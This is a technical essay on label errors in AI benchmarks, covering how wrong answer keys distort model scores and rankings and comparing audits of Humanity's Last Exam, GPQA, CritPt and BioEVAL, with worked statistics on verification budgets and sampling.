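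Adding items doesn't reduce the error from wrong labels. If 1% of labels are wrong and a 90% accurate model never gives the incorrect answer in the label, its score is about 0.9 points too low, close to the standard error with 1,000 items. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, but the score is still 0.9 points too low. Beyond about 1,100 items, wrong labels distort this model's score more than sampling does.

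If two models lose the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. Wrong labels can reverse it when the weaker model repeats the labels' mistakes more often. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong:

| | Correct answers on 990 sound items | Matches with 10 wrong labels | Score | Actually right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 980 | 1 | 981 | 989 |
| Model B | 977 | 6 | 983 | 981 |

Model A gives more correct answers, but Model B gets the higher score. On 1,000 items, chance alone could easily produce a two-point lead. With ten times as many items and the same proportions, the effect of chance would mostly average out, but Model B would still be ahead.

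In general, let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, $g$ the better model's lead on the sound items, and $d$ how much more often the weaker model repeats a wrong label. The ranking reverses when

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,g$$

Since $d$ can't exceed 1, a 1% label error rate can reverse a lead of at most about one percentage point, and a 5% rate can reverse a lead of at most about 5.3 points. This matters most for strong models, whose scores on a nearly solved benchmark often differ by less than a point.

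Models do repeat such mistakes. When Guo rescored the best classifier on the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, about 26% of its apparent errors were right, but 13% of its apparent successes were wrong because the label named something that wasn't in the photograph. The classifier had more successes than errors, so the two corrections nearly cancelled out and its score hardly changed.

Model rankings hardly moved there, but they changed far more in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). That paper tested 16 AI agents on part of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. After the researchers corrected the faulty examples, agents gained 16.4 correct answers and lost 8.0 on average. They moved an average of five places in the ranking, and as many as nine places up or down. Even modest corrections could have reordered the agents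 if their original scores were close together, as is common on leaderboards.

A builder who only wants to rank models might still do best with a single label per item. In Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, the setting is a fixed budget of labels for comparing two classifiers on a task with two possible answers. If each label is correct with probability $q$ and the better classifier leads by $\epsilon$, its expected lead on the test is $(2q-1)\epsilon$ when label errors are unrelated to the classifiers' errors. The chance that the worse classifier wins or ties is at most

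$$e^{-N(2q-1)^2\epsilon^2/2}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. What counts is therefore $N(2q-1)^2$. Suppose the builder can buy 300 labels that are each 80% accurate. One label on each of 300 items gives 300 × 0.6² = 108. Three labels on each of 100 items raise the accuracy of the majority label to 89.6%, but give only 100 × 0.792² = 63.

Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that single labels are better, so Dorner and Hardt used a sharper theorem to show that they are whenever the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and single labels were consistently best.

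Dorner and Hardt list exceptions to their theorem, and adversarial benchmarks fit them well. One exception is when new items cost more than a negligible amount, and writing them is the main expense here. Another is when the builder wants to know a model's exact accuracy as well as its rank. The theorem also compares fixed majority votes, while verifiers of adversarial examples can reject an item. Dorner and Hardt leave open whether buying a third label only when the first two disagree would make several labels per item more competitive.

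The next table uses the cost formula to show roughly what $2,000 buys at $1.00 per candidate and $0.10 per vote, for candidates like those in the worked example but with only two possible labels. With two labels, verifiers repeat a writer's mistake more often, so the rules leave more wrong labels than before. The last column is $N(2q-1)^2$, the number of perfectly labelled examples that would give the same bound.

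| Rule | Accepted examples | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of perfect examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 2,000 | 33% | 222 |
| One of one | 1,091 | 11% | 660 |
| Two plus a tie-breaker | 1,026 | 5.5% | 813 |
| Three of five | 863 | 3.0% | 763 |
| Four of five | 658 | 0.5% | 646 |

The first vote makes by far the biggest difference, and the choice after that matters less. Three of five reaches about 840 if the builder stops voting early. Four of five is worse than the tie-breaker for ranking models but better for measuring accuracy, where the remaining 5.5% of wrong labels would be a serious problem.

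These figures assume that the wrong labels don't favour either model. Among adversarial candidates they may well favour one, because the target model was usually right on the mislabelled ones. The target model therefore tends to lose a point for each false acceptance, and perhaps related models do too. If one of these is the better model in a comparison, the errors can give the worse model a higher expected score. Dorner and Hardt point out that the chance of identifying the better model then approaches zero as items are added, and that several labels per item can restore the right order.

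Research on subjective tasks gives the opposite advice about votes. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simulation to datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. It compared two simulated models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as people and one that drew from that distribution with noise added, to find the smallest number of ratings that could reliably tell them apart. For every dataset, at most 1,000 ratings in total were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

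The two results concern different measurements. Dorner and Hardt score models against the label most people would choose, whereas the measures that benefited most from extra ratings in the simulation compare whole label distributions, which a few votes estimate poorly. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item can make comparisons more reproducible at a fixed budget. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters for the chatbot dataset from 40 to 100 on one measure. But these budgets count only ratings and exclude the cost of the items. At a dollar per candidate, a builder would want 100 votes on an example only if the goal was to measure how opinion is divided.

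### Checking only the test set

Verifying only the development and test sets can save a lot of money. The pass rates that Bartolo and colleagues report imply that their 6,000 development and test questions took about 21,000 verifier answers. Applying the same rule to all 36,000 questions would have taken about 127,000. At ten cents per answer, the difference is over $10,000, compared with a total project cost of $27,000.

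*Adversarial NLI* did not check the training examples on which the model agreed with the writer. Few of these should be mislabelled, since the writer and the model would have to make the same mistake. In the worked example with a 90% accurate model, 0.3% of them have wrong labels, compared with a third of the candidates, on which the writer and the model disagreed. Money for checking training data is therefore better spent on the candidates.

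### Auditing a sample

A builder can also audit a random sample to estimate how many of a benchmark's labels are wrong. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did this for its 959 multiple-choice questions, which test whether misleading passages cause models to answer wrongly. Each question comes with a correct passage, a false one, and a true one about the wrong year, place or person. Two annotators independently reviewed 150 questions, and both approved 149 of them.

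One fault in 150 is a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 3.7%, so the whole set could contain as many as 35 faulty questions. The interval is calculated for a simple random sample, but the team sampled some sources more heavily than others. The team checked only 30 of the 400 questions about minimum wages and found no faults, which would be unsurprising even if 9% of the 400 were faulty. A rate that high is unlikely, however, because these questions came from fixed templates.

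The interval also covers only the faults that annotators were asked to look for. Wang and colleagues told them to assume that the source facts were correct and to check whether each passage supported its intended answer, so a question based on a wrong minimum wage in a database would pass. The annotators saw the gold answer and didn't fully assess the other options. The result shows that most questions were built as intended, but it doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. The team also didn't choose the questions because a model had failed them, so candidates written to fool a model would probably have more faults.

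It's also unclear how many faults the annotators would have caught. They answered "yes" to 898 of 900 questions about the items, which could mean that the items were good or that the annotators were too accepting. A builder can find out by mixing in items known to be faulty. Guo did this with a single auditor, who missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but didn't flag any correct ones. Correcting for these misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels in part of ImageNet-Hard from 41% to 57%. Because the miss rate was measured on only 14 wrong labels, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

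Small audits can easily miss a moderate error rate. If 1.5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, as under the tie-breaker rule, a random sample of 150 examples will contain no wrong labels about 10% of the time. An auditor who misses 29% of wrong labels would find none in such a sample about 20% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, the builder needs an auditor who catches every wrong label to find none in 299 random examples. If the auditor misses 29% of wrong labels, the sample must be about 420 examples.

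An audit leaves errors outside its sample in place, and sometimes those inside it too. Wang and colleagues had finalized their release before the audit and left in the one faulty question it found. Auditing earlier lets a builder respond to a bad result by buying more votes on every example or by rechecking the riskiest group. In the worked example, the 29% of accepted examples that needed a third vote contain nearly two thirds of the wrong labels, so they are the natural group to recheck first.

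*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes another way to choose which labels to check, for a benchmark that asks which meaning of a word applies in a sentence. Instead of having experts review all 4,917 items, the researchers ranked them by how strongly several models' answers contradicted the label. Experts then judged only the suspicious items, under a two-of-three rule fixed in advance. The paper suggests also checking a random sample of unflagged items, because the ranking can miss wrong labels that the models agree with. If experts checked 300 such items and found no errors, fewer than about 1% of the unflagged labels would probably be wrong, provided that the experts rarely miss an error.

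## Verifying expert-written questions that frontier models fail

Benchmark builders can realistically collect five votes per example when any careful reader can judge the answer. But for a research-level question in physics or biology, they may struggle to find even two qualified people, and each may need an hour to work out the answer.

### How Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised the project and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

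Writers first ran each question on several frontier models. A question with a short written answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since a model can guess. Each remaining question then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who scored it and suggested changes. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions.

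Reviewers had to judge whether a question was precise and hard enough, and whether it had a single objectively correct answer. They could see the writer's solution, but they weren't expected to verify it fully if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a long derivation could therefore enter the exam when only its writer had confirmed the answer.

A verifier can catch some mistakes in five minutes. One physics question asks for the ratio of $1-\cos\theta$ for two pairs of stars. The ratio can't be negative because $1-\cos\theta$ never is, but the answer key gives $-\sqrt{2}$. Ansari and colleagues found that the question's writer had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The correct answer is $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59.

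Writers made over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to reviewers. If the writers' answers were wrong in only 5% of attempts, and the models matched 5% of those wrong answers by accident, about 3,300 questions with wrong answers would have reached the reviewers, a quarter of what they received. This estimate is rough because many attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

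### How GPQA used experts and non-experts

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that experts could answer but other clever people couldn't, even with a search engine.

An expert in the same field first tried to answer each question, then saw the writer's answer and explanation and suggested improvements. After the writer revised the question, a second expert answered it. Three non-experts, who were experts in other fields, also tried it with full access to the web and spent over half an hour on average. A question entered the main set if at least one of the two experts chose the writer's answer and at least one non-expert didn't. The stricter "Diamond" subset has 198 questions that, in general, both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

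Experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time and non-experts 34%; guessing would give 25%. The experts' figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised once they had read the explanation. Rein and colleagues had experts answer before seeing the key, which makes their agreement stronger evidence for the label. Reading the explanation afterwards helped separate the experts' own mistakes from faults in the question.

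Suppose an expert is right 65% of the time and, when wrong, picks each of the three wrong options equally often. At least one of two experts would then confirm 88% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones. Both would confirm 42% of correct answers and 1.4% of wrong ones. The Diamond rule therefore accepts far fewer wrong answers than the main rule, but it also discards more than half of the questions with correct answers.

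GPQA's filter also treats wrong answer keys differently from the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. A wrong key makes a question look hard for both models and non-experts, so selecting for either group's failures could let it through. But a wrong key also makes most experts fail, and GPQA counted expert failures against a question. Humanity's Last Exam did not require a second expert to solve a question before accepting it.

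Paying experts to solve the questions would have been expensive, but perhaps affordable. With two experts per question, each spending half an hour, the final set would have taken about 2,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $250,000, half of the prize money. Finding two experts for each specialised topic may have been harder than paying them.

### What auditors found in biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and reported that 29% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. It gave a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, but a simple random sample would need about 580 questions to give an interval that narrow, so the real uncertainty may be larger. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last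 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the company combined human review with AI analysis and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

One faulty question asks how long a pharmacist can use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant US standard as applying that limit only to vials, and concluded that the pharmacist must use an ampule immediately. Another question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only about five atoms of it, predictions suggest it would be a solid, and papers that list the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse blamed "gotcha" questions like this one on the exam's incentives, because writers had to find something that models got wrong.

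The organisers had run two audits of their own, each on a sample of 200 questions. They recruited university students to solve the questions in full, and any objection went back and forth between the student, the question's writer and the organisers until all three agreed. They used the first audit to find common kinds of faulty question, revised or removed those questions, and then drew a new sample. From these audits, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

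After FutureHouse published its result, the organisers had several experts review biology, chemistry and health questions. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%. The 18% figure applies only to those subjects, although people have quoted it as the error rate of the whole exam.

The choice of rule changes the figure from 25% to 18%, because further expert review cleared more than a quarter of the questions that at least one expert had disputed. If further review had rejected the same share of FutureHouse's objections, its 29% figure would have fallen to about 21%.

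### Checking the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the writer's explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers consistently differed from the key. Internal experts then passed a question only if they found no fault in its wording or answer and no serious ambiguity.

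| Outcome | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then passed | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of the exam is wrong. Some of the 1,143 revised questions had a correct answer and only a faulty explanation. The published scores make it possible to estimate how many had a fault that affects scoring. Correcting an explanation doesn't change a model's score, so the model's overall gain should equal its gain on the questions with corrected wording or answers, multiplied by their share of the exam:

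$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{gain on the whole exam}}{\text{gain on the corrected questions}}$$

For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%. It is also 26% for four of the other six models in the published table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions probably had wording or an answer that needed correction. Some corrections fixed only notation or formatting, so the share with a wrong answer must be lower.

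The uncertain group shows how hard it is to find qualified verifiers. The team put a question in this group if settling it required specialist knowledge they didn't have, an outside authority or an unstated assumption, or if the experts couldn't agree. Among questions that hadn't passed the first stage, most of the physics answers remained uncertain, but in mathematics the reviewers reached a verdict on nearly all of them and judged 37% wrong.

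### Two reviews of the physics questions

Two groups of physicists published reviews in September 2026. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed reliable answers to test whether AI systems can find mistakes in written reasoning. They started with 228 physics questions and removed those with images, those with multiple-choice options and those that didn't need several steps of physical reasoning. They read the remaining 99 closely and found 16 where the exam's answer was incorrect or physically impossible, which they reported to the organisers.

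Yeadon and colleagues also dropped questions for other reasons. One asks for a material's fatigue life, which requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard. They set aside 9 of the 99 questions for a pilot, dropped 11 of the other 90 as ill-posed, inconsistent or open to more than one answer, and corrected the answers to 14 of the remaining 79. So 25 of the 90 questions (28%) had some fault, compared with the 16% that had a wrong or unphysical answer.

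Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of the 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on all five attempts. Those 86 are 43% of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, and the auditors didn't look for faults in the 104 questions outside the 98. They counted a missing assumption as a fault if a solver needed it to reach the intended answer and couldn't infer it from the question.

The reviewers were physics PhD students, who saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review. Seeing these first may have made them more willing to side with the model. Two students reviewed 84 of the questions and disagreed on 24. In all 24 cases, one student blamed the question or its key, while the other blamed the model (13 cases) or the grading (11 cases). A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

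Even if the third reviewers had found no fault in any of the 24 disputed questions, at least 62 faulty ones would have remained, or 31% of the exam's text-only physics questions. That is close to the 28% Yeadon and colleagues reported. Much of the apparent gap between 16 wrong answers in 99 and 86 faulty questions in 98 therefore comes from what each team counted and how it chose its questions.

### Why the estimates differ

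| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phan and colleagues | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Disagreement that remained after discussion with the writer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several experts | About 18% |
| Same review, looser rule | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one dissenting expert | 25% |
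| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Direct conflict with published evidence | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text-only | Wording or answer corrected | About 26%, inferred from scores |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 multi-step physics questions | Incorrect or unphysical answer | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 physics questions that one model kept failing | Wrong answer, ambiguity or missing assumption | 88%, or at least 43% of all 202 |

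The lowest estimates of the error rate come from auditors who looked for wrong answers and let the question's writer reply, or who counted only incorrect or impossible answers. The estimates are higher when auditors also count ambiguity and missing assumptions, and when one person's objection is enough to mark a question as flawed. They are much higher still when auditors examine only questions that a strong model has failed.

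Subject matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from the other differences. Only the organisers used the same definition on different sets of subjects, and their reviews gave 15.4% for all subjects and 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Sampling error could easily explain a gap that small.

The broader definition is often more useful for interpreting a model's score, because a model loses the point whether it assumes a million load cycles or gives a correct answer that is marked wrong because of an error in the key. The narrower definition is better for judging the writers' accuracy, because an expert who knows the subject well can still write an ambiguous question.

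### Research experience and the writer's right of reply

Phan and colleagues, the organisers, advise caution about outside audits because some questions draw on what contributors learned in their own research, so a search of published papers may not confirm the answer. They also note that a single reviewer can miss something decisive, such as an old paper or a basic concept from a neighbouring field. They therefore recommend using several reviewers and letting the question's writer respond.

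A question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, shows why a writer's reply can help. It asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the answer key gives nectar. The writer cites "several papers" without naming them. FutureHouse found records of related insects feeding on nectar but none for snakeflies. One study of insects' stomach contents found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. An auditor can't tell from this evidence whether the key reflects a rare observation or a mistake, but the writer could settle the matter by naming one of the papers.

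A correction by Zhai and colleagues shows what practical knowledge can add. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a small "draft" model suggests the next words and the main "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asks how often suggestions should be accepted if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip, and their rounding errors make the probabilities slightly different. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, arguing that the original confused hardware effects with the theory.

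The new answer is right for the idealised algorithm. But an engineer who has run this test might defend the old one, because tiny differences in probability do cause an occasional rejection. A better fix may be to state in the question whether it is about the algorithm or a real machine. The writer would probably have pointed this out if asked.

A right of reply can also bias an audit. Writers want to defend their questions, and some will have won prizes for them. Organisers have an interest in a low published error rate, and they took part in the discussions in the audits of 200 questions. An auditor who has spent an hour on a problem may defer to someone who has spent years on the topic, even when the auditor is right. Because one side had the last word in each case, the 15.4% could be too low and FutureHouse's 29% too high.

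A fairer process would have the writer respond in writing, with a source or a derivation, and another expert decide without knowing who took which side. If the answer rests on the writer's unpublished experience, that expert may be unable to decide either. The writer may well be right, but a benchmark builder cannot tell such a question from one with a confident wrong answer. Leaving the question out of the score, as Zhai and colleagues' "uncertain" label allows, avoids penalising a model over an answer that only the writer can confirm.

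### Repairing or removing faulty questions

Reviewers can remove a question once they judge it faulty, but to repair it, someone has to work out the right answer or find the missing assumption, and others have to check the result. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams independently propose repairs, first to the wording, then to the solution, then to the answer. Models suggested further repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. The team didn't repair questions that couldn't be fixed without changing what they tested.

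Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which left 116. On two smaller physics benchmarks, also written by experts, they repaired most of the faulty questions and dropped the rest. CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, had faults in 30 of its 50 questions, of which they repaired 29 and dropped one. They found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they examined, repaired 19 and dropped two.

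Many repairs stated a convention that the writer had assumed. One CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a well-known model of a magnet. Physicists describe the spins in such models in two common ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The auditors wrote out the formula in full, which left only one correct answer without making the physics easier.

A repair can introduce new mistakes, which are hard for auditors to catch when they have few colleagues to check their work. On these two benchmarks, a single expert handled each problem. The experts could use AI tools but were responsible for verifying the results themselves. They didn't have CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own. If an expert relied too heavily on a model's derivation, the new answer key would favour that model and others like it.

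Removing faulty questions is a poor choice when a benchmark is small or the faults are widespread. Dropping all 30 faulty questions from CMT-Benchmark would have left only 20. Removal can also change what a benchmark covers, since questions in a field with many conflicting conventions are more likely to be removed.

### What corrected answers do to model scores

Zhai and colleagues ran models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after their corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer they changed.

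| Model | Whole exam, before | After | Corrected questions, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
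| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every model's score by between about 8 and 12 points but barely changed the ranking. No model overtook another, although two that had tied moved slightly apart. The gaps between models did change, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from trailing Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.1 points to trailing it by 2.4. The team works for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of the others.

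The corrected questions were also easier than the rest of the exam, especially for the weaker models. If they make up 26% of the exam, Grok 4.1 Fast got about 24% of the remaining questions right, compared with 43% of the corrected ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 40% and 52%. Plausibly, many of the corrected questions were never very hard. The models that screened them may have answered correctly but been marked wrong because of the faulty key, which let ordinary questions into an exam meant to contain only hard ones.

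The gain would be less impressive if clearer wording made some questions easier than their writers intended, or if the new answers moved closer to the answers models tend to produce. The second may have happened because models helped find faults and propose repairs. The published scores aren't enough to separate these effects, but a benchmark builder could test for the second by comparing these repairs with ones that experts made without models.

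Removing questions can also raise a model's score without any additional correct answers. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty ones. The original score equals about 95.5 correct answers out of 202, and 95.5 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%, which is above the new score. A model should not lose points on faulty questions, so this doesn't make the new score wrong. But because the two scores come from different sets of questions, their difference doesn't measure how many answers were regraded.

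On CritPt, most of the score increase came before the auditors changed any questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on all 70 problems. On the 56 that the auditors examined, it scored 82.6% with the original wording, the auditors' answers and a different grading procedure. Repairing the wording and dropping two problems raised this to 87.5%. The auditors attribute most of the gap to differences in grading, not to badly written questions. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version. The similarity of the two corrected scores is encouraging, although the models, questions and grading differed.

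### The bias in auditing only what models fail

Auditing a strong model's failures is an efficient way to find faulty questions, but it overstates the exam's error rate. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 100 of them. A model solves 80% of the sound questions and gives the key's wrong answer on 20% of the faulty ones, about as often as the best models did on the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected. It has 260 apparent failures, 180 on sound questions and 80 on faulty ones. An auditor who reads only these failures finds that the key is wrong for 31% of them, although the rate for the whole exam is 10%.

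This auditor also misses the 20 wrong answers that the model matched. Removing only the other 80 gives the model a score of 740 out of 920, or 80.4%, when it should be 80%. The error is small here because the model seldom repeats a wrong answer. It would be larger if the model had learned the wrong answers, for instance because the exam had leaked into its training data.

Auditing only the questions that one model fails can also bias a comparison in that model's favor. Ansari and colleagues audited questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed. GPT-5.6-Sol led Fable 5 by 0.3 points on the exam's physics questions before the audit and by 3.0 points afterwards. Faulty questions that only Fable 5 failed were never audited, so they still counted against it. The 3.0-point lead is smaller than the standard error of about 3.8 points for 116 questions, so the bias may not have caused it. Auditing every question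 that either model failed would have treated them more equally.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, included easy questions in their audit for comparison. Their bioengineering benchmark began with 380 multiple-choice questions from 22 research groups. After testing 21 models, the team took the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly, then shuffled them together so that the reviewers wouldn't know which were which.

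| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove | Votes to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hardest for models | 4 | 14 | 2 | 36% of 109 |
| 20 easiest for models | 15 | 5 | 0 | 78% of 122 |

Experts from 17 groups cast 231 votes on BioEVAL questions, with a median of five per question. A panel like this needs a threshold for reaching a verdict, just as a group of crowd workers does. For example, the threshold could be at least three votes with two thirds in agreement. Two of three experts would then be enough, but a panel of five would need four to agree, because three of five is only 60%. At least one question received only two votes, too few for a verdict under this threshold.

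Reviewers often objected to the wording of the hardest questions, including superlatives such as "most effectively enhances", and to questions with more than one defensible answer. They flagged 80% of these 20 questions, but they also wanted changes to five questions, a quarter of those that every model got right. An audit of only the hardest questions would have missed those five. Their answer keys are probably right, since 21 models agreed with the writer, but a model can pick the intended option even when a question is poorly worded.

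Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 flagged questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359. The best model scored 90%, compared with roughly 86% with the flagged questions included. Ye and colleagues didn't audit the 340 questions between the two extremes. Some models failed many of those, and auditing a random sample would show how many more need revision.
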